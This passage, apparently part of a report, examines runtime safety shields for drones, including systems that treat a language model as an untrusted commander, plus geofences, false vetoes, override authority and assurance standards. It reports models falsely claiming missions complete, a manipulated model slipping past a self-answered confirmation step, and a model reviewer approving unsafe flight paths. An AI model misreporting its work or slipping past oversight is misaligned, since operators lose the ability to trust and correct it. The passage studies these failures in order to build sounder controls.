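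*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) avoids vague commands by giving the model a fixed set of tools. The model writes a whole plan as a list of tool calls, and a separate layer checks each movement against an altitude band and a geofence. If a target is outside the geofence, the layer aborts the call and returns the reason so the model can write a new plan. If the altitude is outside the band, the layer changes it to a permitted altitude.

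Changing the altitude can be riskier than refusing the command. Suppose a plan climbs to 60 metres to clear a 50-metre building, and the ceiling is 40 metres. At the corrected altitude, the drone flies straight at the building, and neither of the layer's two rules covers this case. Uysal and colleagues tried the system on 108 requests in simulation, eight of which asked for safety violations. They describe the experiments as preliminary and report no success rates.

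### DroneServer's sequence of checks

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) ran a much larger test in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*. Their system, DroneServer, is a program on the ground that gives a language model 98 tools for flying a drone. They treat the model as an "untrusted commander", so every tool call must pass a fixed sequence of checks before the server sends anything to the aircraft. The table shows examples of these checks for the blood delivery.

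| Order | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and permissions | A client with permission only to read telemetry can't command a flight |
| 2 | State | The aircraft's current state must allow the command |
| 3 | Danger level | Cutting the motors ranks as more dangerous than reading the battery level |
| 4 | Rate limit | The model can't repeat a destructive command many times in a row |
| 5 | Confirmation | Erasing the flight logs requires a second request |
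| 6 | Bounds | Altitude, speed and coordinates must be within set limits |
| 7 | Geofence | The hospital must be inside the permitted area |
| 8 | Preconditions | The aircraft must be ready to carry out the command |

When a call fails, the server returns the identifier of the broken rule and a remedy the model can act on. For a target outside the fence, the remedy might be to choose one inside it. This seems to work well. In each of 27 routine flights, the server refused at least one command because of its bounds, geofence, preconditions or confirmation rule, and the model still completed 22 of those flights. Ramos Silva and Burke didn't test refusals without an explanation, so the result doesn't show how much the explanation helped.

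If the checking software has an error, the server blocks the command, because a bug could otherwise let it through unchecked. But blocking every command could trap an aircraft in the air, so the server places fewer restrictions on commands that recover the aircraft. An emergency stop that lands the drone or sends it home needs no confirmation and has no rate limit. When telemetry is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement or add energy but still accepts recovery commands.

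These principles conflict if the software fails while checking a request to land. The drone then needs a way to land that doesn't go through the server, such as the autopilot's failsafe or a safety pilot's radio.

The word "guardrail" sometimes refers to something much weaker than a veto. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), the guardrails are short texts that the software adds to the model's prompt to remind it to check the drones' state again or complete a missing step. They may prevent mistakes, but they can't veto an action because the model may ignore them.

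DroneServer's geofence checks each target and each uploaded mission against the area the aircraft must stay inside. Checking the target is enough if the boundary has no inward corners, because a straight flight between two points inside the area never leaves it. Checking only the target wouldn't be enough for the blood delivery, where the direct route to a legal destination crosses a closed zone.

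### Results in simulation

Ramos Silva and Burke tested eleven core models from four providers on two simulated autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. One model counts twice because they ran it with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model attempted each of eight missions five times on each autopilot. They scored the flights from telemetry and logs that the models couldn't alter.

Six of the missions were routine, such as flying a square or returning to the launch point. Eight models passed at least 90% of these on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. These rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers repeated some failed flights after repairing the server but never replaced a successful one.

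One mission was to fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the geofence. In 48 of the 110 trials, the model declined and sent no command. In the other 62, DroneServer rejected every command that would have taken the aircraft across the fence, and no aircraft left the permitted area. Ramos Silva and Burke also flew this mission through MAVLinkMCP, the open-source server from which they developed DroneServer. MAVLinkMCP has no geofence, and the aircraft left the area in 9 of 30 trials.

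This is good evidence that a fixed check is worth having even when a model often declines by itself, but weaker evidence that the fence would stop every violation, because all 62 refusals were of the same order. Comparing a distant point with a boundary should give the same answer every time. A target one metre outside the fence, or an uploaded route that briefly crosses it, would be a harder test.

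In other trials, a confirmation step that the model itself answered did not restrain a manipulated model, while limits outside the model's reach held.

A fixed script that called the same tools also passed all eight routine and safety missions, faster than the models and with exact timing. For a blood delivery along a known route, a script is the better proposer. A language model helps when the task isn't fixed in advance. In a separate test, the core models had to look up the nearest hospital in a map service, fly there and return. They succeeded in 37 of 51 trials.

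### Seconds between commands

The server's checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, during which the blood-delivery drone travels about 2 millimetres. A model turn, the time from one tool call to the next, took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds depending on the model, during which the drone travels 12 to 62 metres. A turn has no upper time limit.

A fast veto doesn't ensure a fast recovery, because DroneServer mostly refuses commands without taking control. After a refusal at 20 m/s, the aircraft would need a fallback manoeuvre from software below the language model. DroneServer steps in without a new command only when it holds a whole mission plan, and then it checks on the aircraft about every two seconds, or every 40 metres at this speed.

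Language models also time actions poorly. One mission asked for a hold of about ten seconds, but only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of the target. The shortest hold was 1.1 seconds and the longest 26.7. A model can let time pass only by making more tool calls, so if each call takes 3.1 seconds, it can hold for 9.3 or 12.4 seconds but not for any time in between. When Ramos Silva and Burke included the hold in the score, the number of models that passed at least 90% of routine missions fell from eight to one on ArduPilot and from seven to three on PX4. A rule that requires the drone to descend within a set time needs a timer outside the model.

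*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that interpret camera images. In PX4 simulations, a query took about 2.3 seconds on average. On a small computer like those a drone might carry, querying the model too often led to collisions before its advice arrived. A fast, simple control loop kept the aircraft stable while the model processed each query.

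### False reports of success

Across Ramos Silva and Burke's experiments, 124 of 1,037 scored flights failed. Of these, 62 ended with a message from the model that the mission was complete. Even if the models reported every successful flight as a success, about 6% of their success reports were false.

The researchers read all 62 transcripts. In 5, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. In 23, a true message from the server looked like confirmation. Most often, the word "success" meant only that the autopilot had accepted a movement command, but the model treated it as proof of arrival. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the model's claim that the mission was complete. One model reported its mission complete alongside a position 1,209 metres from the launch point.

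Mistaking an accepted command for a completed one can be dangerous. Suppose the model commands the blood-delivery drone to fly to the hospital's landing pad, receives "success" when the command is accepted, and immediately commands a landing. Landing is allowed at the hospital, but the drone is still over a street. The shield has to check the landing command against the drone's measured position, and the server should report arrival only when telemetry confirms it.

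The same applies to any other fact that affects a verdict, such as whether the drone has completed an earlier step of the mission.

### Defects and limits

Testing exposed faults in DroneServer's safety layer. An altitude-ceiling check could have hidden a geofence breach, and an emergency-stop mode that cut the motors needed no confirmation. The team fixed both on 19 August 2026, eight days after the first scored flight. A model had used this stop mode in one trial, but the simulated aircraft was on the ground with its motors already off.

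The repaired server behaved as specified in 29 tests of attack and misuse. However, Ramos Silva and Burke wrote those tests and also directed the development of the checks, so they could have overlooked the same problem in both. They report that nobody outside the team tested the system.

The geofence is two-dimensional, with a separate altitude limit. This works for a zone with a single ceiling, but not for airspace whose boundary changes with height. DroneServer can also veto only commands that pass through it, not those that another ground station sends directly to the autopilot.

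The team scored 27 real flights with two small quadcopters, and 25 succeeded. The server refused in-flight commands to leave the fence five times. In one of these tests, a script commanded the drone to fly to a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. All the flights were in netted cages with a ceiling of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 m/s. At that speed, a drone that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 0.4 metres, compared with 40 metres for the blood-delivery drone, so the flights barely tested whether a refusal comes early enough.

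### Reviewing the plan before it reaches the shield

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* describes a system that tests whether a legal flight makes sense, which DroneServer's fixed checks don't do. A language model interprets clues to a missing person's location, such as a red hat in a lake, and proposes where the drones should search next. The proposal then goes through several layers of review.

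One layer compares the proposal with the estimated probabilities of five search strategies. If one strategy clearly leads, the drone may follow it without permission but needs a person's approval to leave it. If several are about equally likely, the drone may switch between them and only has to notify the operator.

Suppose searching the area around the starting point has a probability of 65% and searching waterways has 12%. A clue with the highest ratings multiplies the weight of the strategy it supports by 1.8, and the software rescales all five strategies to total 100%. The red hat therefore raises waterways to about 20% and lowers the leading strategy to about 59%, so switching still needs approval.

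This layer depends on the language model, which rates each clue's relevance and meaning. If the model wrongly gave three clues in a row the highest ratings, the waterways strategy would rise to 44% and overtake the leading strategy at 41%, and the drones could then switch to it without asking.

A second layer weighs the expected value of an action against the resources it would use. A drone may take a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, but if a detour would use a lot of resources, it has to refer the decision to a person or to the swarm's planner.

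Next, three separate language-model reviewers check the plan, one each for safety, ethical and regulatory problems. If a plan crosses protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, the regulatory reviewer might flag the violation while the ethical reviewer rates it as justified. A person decides when the reviewers can't agree.

Finally, a fixed safety envelope limits the flight with geofences, a minimum altitude, a maximum range and a battery reserve. A language model's output cannot change these limits.

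| Layer | An error it could catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy probabilities | Leaving a well-supported search because of one weak clue | A series of clues that the model misinterprets |
| Cost and benefit | A long detour to photograph a rag | A short detour through a closed zone |
| Language-model reviewers | Filming a private garden that no geofence covers | A problem that all three models overlook |
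| Fixed safety envelope | Any flight across a stored boundary | A legal search in the wrong place |

The researchers evaluated the design in a simplified simulation with seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. They report that it behaved as expected but don't give an error rate for any layer. The simulation also left out take-off and collision avoidance, so it didn't test the envelope in realistic flight.

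Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Five stages in a row would take at least two and a half minutes, and the blood-delivery drone would travel 3 km in that time. Newer models may be faster, but this kind of review should happen before a change of plan, while the fixed envelope can act during the flight.

### A check that does not use a language model

Members of the same research group later replaced part of the review. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that criticises its own plan can repeat the mistake it made when planning. Their check instead calculates how likely the missing person is to be in each area. It multiplies a score for how easily the person could have reached the area by a score for how strongly features such as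 trails and shorelines attract lost people.

The check accepts a plan to search an area if the area ranks high and is nearly as likely as the best area. It refers borderline plans to a person and rejects the rest. When the clue was near the expected search area, the check accepted 53% of plans, referred 43% and rejected 5%. When the clue was in a remote place, it accepted 26%, referred 30% and rejected 44%. The check responds to distance and terrain, but Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues didn't measure how many of the rejected plans were bad.

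Approvals rose when the software first updated its probabilities with the clue's location. The update makes sense if the clue is real evidence, but the software makes it because the language model has judged the clue relevant, so a mistake about the clue can affect both the plan and the check. Such mistakes were rare in these tests, where the model accepted none of the ten irrelevant clues and missed three of the 50 relevant ones.

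### How often a model reviewer is wrong

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) reports one of the few measured error rates for a language model that reviews drone flights. The system checks AI-written drone programs in two stages before flight. The first looks for code errors, nonexistent commands and missing parts of the mission. The second runs the program in a simulator, and for complex missions a language model reviews the resulting path. If either stage finds a problem, the AI rewrites the program.

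The code check and the path review catch different mistakes. With only the code check, delivery programs flew the drone into a building in 8 of 10 runs, because their code was valid even though the route was unsafe. When programs could be rewritten up to three times, 44% of runs succeeded with the code check alone, 56% with the path review alone and 88% with both.

Experts judged 15 of the simulated paths and rejected 12. The model reviewer accepted 3 of those 12, a false-acceptance rate of 25%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 53%, but even 9% is far too high for a hard constraint. Repeating the review would probably not help much, because the model gave the same verdict three times in a row on 14 of the 15 paths. The 88% success rate may also be too high, because a run counts as successful when the system's own stages accept it.

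After an expert had reviewed each one, Astu and colleagues also flew three accepted programs on a small real drone, and all three flights succeeded. They conclude that the model reviewer can't provide assurance on its own.

Part of the reviewer's job doesn't need a language model. The reviewer receives the path as a list of coordinates and the obstacles as a written description, and judges whether the drone kept clear. If the obstacles were stored as shapes, ordinary software could calculate the clearance at every point and reject any path that came too close. That would leave the model to check things that are harder to write as a formula, such as whether the program does everything the user asked.

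## False vetoes and the human power to override

The model reviewer that Astu and colleagues tested accepted some flight paths that experts had rejected. A shield can also make the opposite mistake and veto a legal action. One false veto rarely does much harm, but a drone makes so many decisions that even a very low error rate produces many false vetoes.

### One false veto per flight

Suppose the blood-delivery drone makes one decision a second, or about 1,000 in a 17-minute flight. If the shield wrongly rejects 0.1% of legal actions, it issues about one false veto per flight. If the proposer suggests a real violation once in 100 flights and the shield always catches it, 100 flights produce about 100 false vetoes and one correct veto.

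In general, let *q* be the share of proposed actions that would break a rule, *s* the share of those that the shield rejects, and *f* the share of legal actions that it rejects. The share of vetoes that are correct is

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

In the example, *q* is 1 in 100,000 and *s* is 1.

| False-veto rate, *f* | False vetoes in 100 flights | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
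| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

Suppose a drone proposes 100,000 legal actions and one real violation per flight. A shield that catches the violation but wrongly rejects one legal action in 100,000 will be wrong in about half of its vetoes. Improving the proposer, the system that suggests actions, increases the share of vetoes that are false. If retraining cut real violations to one in 1,000 flights, false vetoes would outnumber true ones by 1,000 to 1, although the shield hadn't changed and the flights had become safer.

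How much a false veto disrupts the mission depends on the fallback manoeuvre. If the drone brakes to a stop at 5 m/s² and immediately speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about four seconds, which hardly matters to the hospital. If it lands or goes home after every veto, and the errors are independent, only 37% of flights (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) reach the hospital. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance in a street where reflections interfere with a sensor, so some routes would be almost free of false vetoes and others nearly unusable.

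A designer can require two failed checks in a row before the shield acts. If errors were independent, this would reduce false vetoes from one per flight to about one in 1,000 flights. The real gain would be smaller, because the conditions that cause a sensor error usually last longer than a second. The drone also travels another 20 metres before the shield acts, so the test has to start that much farther from the boundary.

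False vetoes also affect how people respond to true ones. In the example, an operator who overrode every veto without looking would be right 99% of the time but would let every violation through. A more careful operator who overrode 95% of false vetoes and mistakenly overrode 10% of true ones would leave five false vetoes in place per 100 flights and let through one violation per 1,000 flights. The override is therefore very useful, but only while the operator keeps examining each case, and a long run of false vetoes gives the operator little reason to do so.

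### Waiting until the last moment in the F-16

In SOFREP, a military news site, a former pilot recalls that the F-16 fighter's old ground-collision software warned pilots to pull up but couldn't take control. Its warnings usually came late, and some were false.

Its replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), can fly the jet. According to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's combat branch, the software predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it temporarily takes control, rolls the jet upright, and starts a 5 *g* climb.

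Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks recovering the aircraft, the system's purpose, last on its list of priorities, below preventing nuisance warnings. This makes sense if pilots would otherwise not want the system. A pilot who expected the jet to pull up in the middle of an attack would have a good reason to switch the system off, and it could then no longer prevent a crash.

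Auto GCAS delays its intervention to avoid nuisance activations. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, states in *Auto GCAS* that the system commands the manoeuvre at the last instant. If a jet is diving wings-level at 200 m/s, 30 degrees below the horizon, a 5 *g* pull bends its path upwards at about 4 *g* after subtracting gravity, so the jet loses about 140 metres before it levels out. One second of delay adds 100 metres. The system can therefore wait until the jet is about 240 metres above flat ground, plus a margin for errors. A pilot who always pulls out of this dive at 400 metres will never trigger it, but would be interrupted every time by a system that acted at 500 metres.

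A drone's shield can wait in the same way, for example by letting the blood-delivery drone hold its speed until it is about 60 metres from the closed zone. For both aircraft, waiting is safe only if the position, the map and the model of the aircraft are accurate.

Pilots can override Auto GCAS, according to Lockheed Martin, but the extent of that power was disputed. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, records that pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. Extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. One likely reason is that the system exists partly for disoriented pilots, who may be sure they are flying level while diving towards the ground.

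The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Two other F-16 pilots died in separate ground collisions in the last two months of that year, when installation had just begun. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force's research laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes.

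These are strong results, though the number of saves doesn't show how often the system activates needlessly. The F-16 is also an easier case than a delivery drone in one important respect, because pilots want to avoid the ground for their own sake and so have little reason to misuse an override. A drone operator who crosses a closed zone mostly puts other people at risk and may gain from doing so. And because Auto GCAS is designed to put non-interference above preventing collisions, its designers may accept failing to prevent a few crashes in order to avoid many needless activations. The designer of a hard constraint has less freedom to make that trade and has to reduce false vetoes mainly through better timing and sensors.

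### DJI's geofences

DJI, the leading maker of small drones, went from automatic blocking to warnings, the reverse of the F-16's change. It introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when there were few rules for consumer drones. In early 2015, one of its Phantom drones crash-landed on the White House grounds. DJI responded with a mandatory software update to restrict flights within 15.5 miles (25 km) of downtown Washington (Cooper, 2015, *Liability concerns for drone co's imposing technical measures*). Senator Schumer's office urged the FAA to make all manufacturers build in such limits.

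That November, DJI announced a broader system, a simple runtime shield in which a human pilot proposed the actions. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app and would not enter restricted airspace. DJI was also working with AirMap, an airspace data company, to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. A mandatory update for the United States and Europe was due from December.

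Pilots could unlock some of DJI's no-fly zones. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a guide for users of a mapping app, includes a step for verifying a phone number and directs pilots who need a "custom unlock" to request authorization on DJI's website. Zones that only produced a warning didn't need to be unlocked.

The manufacturer, DJI, held the human override, so a pilot with an airport's permission to fly could still have to ask DJI to unlock the area. Blocking such a flight is a false veto, even if the map and the GPS position are perfect, because the software has no record of the permission. A fire crew called to a blaze beside an airport would have had to ask DJI during the emergency, unless it had unlocked the area in advance.

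DJI removed its no-fly-zone blocks in stages. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* dates the change to January 2024 in several European countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Belgium. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025. In the United States, DJI replaced its own zone data with the FAA's from 13 January 2025 and turned its restricted zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, the app would still show a warning over places such as airports and nuclear power plants, but would no longer stop the drone.

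DJI was facing a possible US ban when it replaced its geofences with advisories. *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that some people suspected retaliation, which DJI denied. The earlier changes in Europe support DJI's account. According to DroneDJ, DJI's reasons were that operators are responsible for obeying the law, that it never had legal authority to enforce no-fly zones, and that pilots would no longer need its approval to unlock one. DJI also described geofencing as an educational tool, which is hard to reconcile with software that stopped drones from entering those zones.

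Critics replied that some pilots ignore warnings. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* called it surprising that DJI would make unlawful flights easier after one of its drones collided with a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) also cited the collision and noted that pilots can bypass the new warning.

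The collision is good evidence that some people fly where they shouldn't. It is weaker evidence for DJI's old system, because it seems to have happened before the change took effect, which would mean the blocks didn't prevent it. DJI has a good point about authority, since a private company is an odd choice to decide who may fly near an airport. But that is a better argument for giving regulators the power to unlock a zone than for removing the block. If the FAA's data define the zones, the FAA could in principle issue the unlock codes too.

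### Whether the law requires a block or a warning

EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's database of laws, defines "geo-awareness" as a function that detects a potential breach of airspace limits and alerts the remote pilot, who can then act. The product rules published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, require both this alert and a way to load zone data into the drone. A European standard for meeting these rules, listed in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, treats geofencing as optional but requires any geofence a manufacturer includes to interact smoothly with the drone's flight controls.

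A warning has to come much earlier than a veto to be equally safe. If a pilot takes 10 seconds to notice, understand and respond to the alert, the blood-delivery drone travels 200 metres and then needs 40 more to stop. The warning must come at least 240 metres from the boundary, compared with 60 for an automatic shield. More legal flights pass within 240 metres of a zone than within 60, so replacing blocks with warnings is likely to produce more false alarms, although each one interferes less with the flight.

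The final version of Part 108, the US rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, is due by 7 December 2026, according to Ryan. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposed rules would require operators to know the flight restrictions along their route. Drones would need technology to detect and avoid other cooperating aircraft automatically, but the fact sheet lists no similar requirement for them to refuse to enter a closed zone.

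The FAA's separate proposal to restrict drones over critical sites also puts the duty on people. The draft rule (FAA, 2026) begins "No person may operate an unmanned aircraft" and doesn't require the aircraft itself to block a prohibited flight. According to *Restricting Drones Near Critical Infrastructure Sites* (2026), a site's operator would call the police if a drone entered. Officials could use the drone's radio identification to find its control station, and the pilot could lose their licence or face fines or criminal charges.

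So a shield that blocks entry does more than these EU rules require, and apparently more than the US proposals would. Its designer is therefore free to decide when it should yield, but will find it harder to defend a false veto as legally required.

Part 108 could also change which vetoes are false. Ryan explains that, under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to these drones. Exceptions include aircraft using airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A shield that made the drone give way to every crewed aircraft would then sometimes veto a flight that had the legal right of way. A designer should probably keep that veto, because the other pilot may not see a small drone in time.

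### Who may set the shield aside

The proposed US rules would give people less direct control over a drone than today's pilots have. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that an operations supervisor would be the "final authority" for safe operation. A flight coordinator would oversee each flight but couldn't steer with a joystick or throttle. *Matt Sloane Read the Entire FAA Part 108 NPRM* (Sloane, 2025) describes the coordinator as a last resort who could give only simple commands, such as to change altitude or return to base. DroneXL adds that a flight might not need a coordinator if the manufacturer's approved instructions didn't require one.

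A shield would test a command to change heading like any other proposed action. The coordinator would need a separate command to override a veto, and the designer has to decide whether to provide one and who may use it.

| Who holds the override | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or flight coordinator | Can look at the situation and respond in seconds | May be tired, or may have proposed the violation |
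| Operating company | Can set one policy and review every override | Earns money from completed deliveries |
| Manufacturer | Understands the shield's faults best | Has no authority over airspace and may respond slowly |
| Aviation authority | Can make the flight legal | Can rarely respond during a flight |

The best choice depends on why the veto was wrong. If the operator has permission to enter a zone, the authority can record it in the zone data before take-off so that the shield won't veto the flight. If a sensor reports a helicopter that isn't there, the coordinator is better placed to check the camera and the traffic display. The ranking of rules is better for real emergencies, because the drone may run out of power before anyone answers.

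An override should cover one rule, in one place, for a short time. If the coordinator overrides the veto triggered by the nonexistent helicopter, the geofence and the battery reserve should stay in force. A single off switch would remove all three protections to correct one error. The designer could require a second person's approval to override a boundary that protects people outside the company, as the ethical governor's two-key rule did for changes to its stored laws.

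False vetoes also take up more of a person's time when that person oversees more drones. Suppose one coordinator oversees 20 drones, each with one false veto in every 1,000 seconds of flight. A false veto then arrives every 50 seconds on average. If checking one properly takes 30 seconds, false vetoes take up 60% of the coordinator's time. With 40 drones they would take 120%, so the coordinator would have to skip some checks or let drones wait. The FAA would evaluate proposals to fly several drones at once case by case, and each evaluation should include the false-veto rate.

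DJI argues in *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let's Make Sure It Works For Everyone* (2025) that the draft's limits on manual control would exclude most existing fleets, including drones that police and fire services send ahead of their crews. Such flights often switch between automatic and manual control. DJI has a commercial interest, because the draft would also exclude its own drones, and Sloane notes that public safety agencies could keep flying under existing waivers. The objection still has merit, because a coordinator who can command only heading, speed and altitude may be able to reject a false veto but not guide the drone through the gap that the shield misjudged.

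### Liability for a wrongful block

According to Cooper, a manufacturer that builds no geofence into its drone is unlikely to be liable if an operator enters a closed zone, as long as no defect in the drone caused the entry. But if the manufacturer builds in a geofence and it fails to stop the drone, the manufacturer may have to share the blame for any injury or damage. Cooper calls the split of liability between manufacturer and operator unclear and suggests that manufacturers might need immunity from such claims.

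This gives manufacturers a reason to provide only warnings. DJI didn't cite liability as a reason for its change, but the change leaves more responsibility with the pilot.

A wrongful block raises the opposite problem. Suppose the shield vetoes a legal route, the drone lands in a car park, and the blood reaches the hospital an hour late. Responsibility would probably depend on the cause:

- If the zone had expired and the company hadn't updated its data, the company looks responsible.
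- If the manufacturer had set an unreasonably cautious threshold, the company might have a claim against the manufacturer.
- If the coordinator could have overridden the veto but ignored it, the company would find it harder to blame the shield.

The law firm Pillsbury explains that Part 108 would place the duty to comply on the operating company, whereas the current rules for small drones place it on the individual operator. But this duty concerns safe and lawful flight, and a delivery delayed by a false veto may still be safe. The hospital's claim might depend more on its contract with the company, which could specify how many deliveries false vetoes may delay.

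Liability also affects where a designer sets the threshold for uncertain sightings. If a manufacturer pays for missed violations but not for false vetoes, it has a reason to make the shield veto any doubtful action. A patient waiting for blood then suffers from the delay, and the manufacturer pays nothing for it. Making the manufacturer pay something for false vetoes would correct this, but if the payments were too high, it might replace the shield with a mere warning.

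Assigning blame requires a record of what the shield did. According to the FAA's fact sheet, operators would have to keep a record of each flight path and report unplanned or precautionary landings. A false veto that forced a landing would therefore appear in the reports, but one that only caused a brief stop might not. DJI objects to a proposed requirement to share all flight data with manufacturers and would limit sharing to accidents and incidents. That would be less work for operators, but a manufacturer that received only accident reports could not count the false vetoes on flights that ended normally. A short log entry for each veto and override, with the rule involved and the sensor readings, would be a reasonable compromise.

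### Operators who fly without a shield

None of these arrangements restrains an operator who chooses to fly without a shield. That person can buy or build a drone without one, or replace the software.

If shields are voluntary, false vetoes will mostly affect careful operators, who are the most likely to install shields. These operators propose few violations, so nearly all of their vetoes will be false. A smuggler flying a drone into a prison can leave the shield off and face no vetoes, which is a fair argument against expecting shields to stop deliberate intruders.

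The possibility that someone will remove a shield is a much weaker argument against shields for delivery companies, because even a careful company can have an outdated map, a corrupted waypoint or a language model that proposes a flight through a closed zone. The authorities have to rely on police, penalties and radio identification to deal with deliberate intruders. Someone willing to remove a shield may also switch off the identification signal, so a site that faces a serious threat needs its own way to detect drones.

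## Showing that the shield itself can be relied on

A company that installs a shield still has to convince a regulator, and the people under the drones' flight path, that it works. This involves three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | For the blood-delivery drone | Evidence that can support it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code does what its rules require | The software correctly determines whether a point is inside the closed zone | Mathematical proof and software tests | Whether the drone really brakes at 5 m/s² |
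| The model of the aircraft matches reality | The drone stops within 40 metres from 20 m/s | Flight tests | Untested conditions and very rare failures |
| The rules capture what people want | The zone is in the right place, and a later delivery is an acceptable price for it | Public scrutiny | Whether the code and the model are right |

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. In the F-16 tests, the software's model stayed within the load limit, but the jet slightly exceeded it. A shield with perfect code and an accurate model could still enforce a zone drawn around the wrong building.

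### Why the monitor needs more assurance than the planner

In conventional aviation, engineers show before a system flies that they developed it with enough rigour for the harm its failure could cause. Software is assigned a level from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, down to E. This approach is hard to apply to neural networks or to bought-in software whose source code is unavailable.

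ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out an alternative. The designer leaves the complicated function unassured and surrounds it with four simpler, assured parts:

- The input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements for consistency.
- The safety monitor determines whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
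- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- The recovery function supplies the fallback manoeuvre.

For the blood-delivery drone, the monitor would compare the drone's distance from the closed zone with a trigger threshold of 60 metres. When the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor selects braking and the switch disconnects the planner. Crossing the threshold is a normal event, but under F3269, crossing the zone's boundary means the whole run-time assurance system has failed.

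Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* how much assurance the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need. The designer works out which level the planner would otherwise have required and applies it to these three parts. If a planner error could be catastrophic, they must meet level A because the planner does not. The monitor can catch the planner's errors, but there is no further check to catch errors in the monitor itself. Meeting this requirement is manageable because comparing a distance with a threshold is much simpler than planning a route.

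ASTM's example of a ground-collision system treats even a licensed human pilot as the unassured function.

F3269 also requires the designer to calculate the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which it can protect the aircraft:

coverage = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

Each *R* is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each *M* is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. Suppose the drone's only recovery function is braking, which works in winds up to 12 m/s, and its only monitor needs a clear view of the sky. A narrow street on a calm day and an open field in a 15 m/s wind are then both outside the coverage, so the designer has to keep the drone out of them.

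The formula by itself would count a place as covered even if its only monitor detected low batteries and its only recovery function turned the drone away from a fence. Nagarajan and colleagues avoid this by requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* recovery function.

ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active. The standard appeals to AI developers partly because they can update the planner after certification with few changes to the approval. But if a retrained planner flies faster or takes new routes, someone has to check that it stays within the shield's coverage. F3269 also lets the designer set the limits, so a design could meet every requirement with a poor definition of a crowd.

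### A separate box with its own position source

Commercial drones typically run their geofence on the same processor as the autopilot, so one failure can disable both. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout drone that stopped responding to commands in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

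NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit that enforces geofences and altitude limits. It has its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter, all of a higher grade than those on a typical drone. For places with poor satellite reception, the NASA team added a second position source that uses small radio transmitters on the ground.

Safeguard has two output lines. The warning line usually runs to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone back. The terminate line runs to a separate mechanism, such as a relay that cuts power to the motors, so it still works if the autopilot fails.

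Each line has its own boundary outside the closed zone. The terminate boundary is a distance *ε* from the zone, where *ε* is the farthest the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary is at a distance *ρε*, where *ρ* is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses. Safeguard recalculates both boundaries during the flight. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at height *h* and speed *v* would travel about *v*√(2*h*/*g*) before hitting the ground.

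| Height | Speed | Terminate boundary | Warning boundary if *ρ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 8 m/s | 20 m | 30 m |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 49 m | 74 m |
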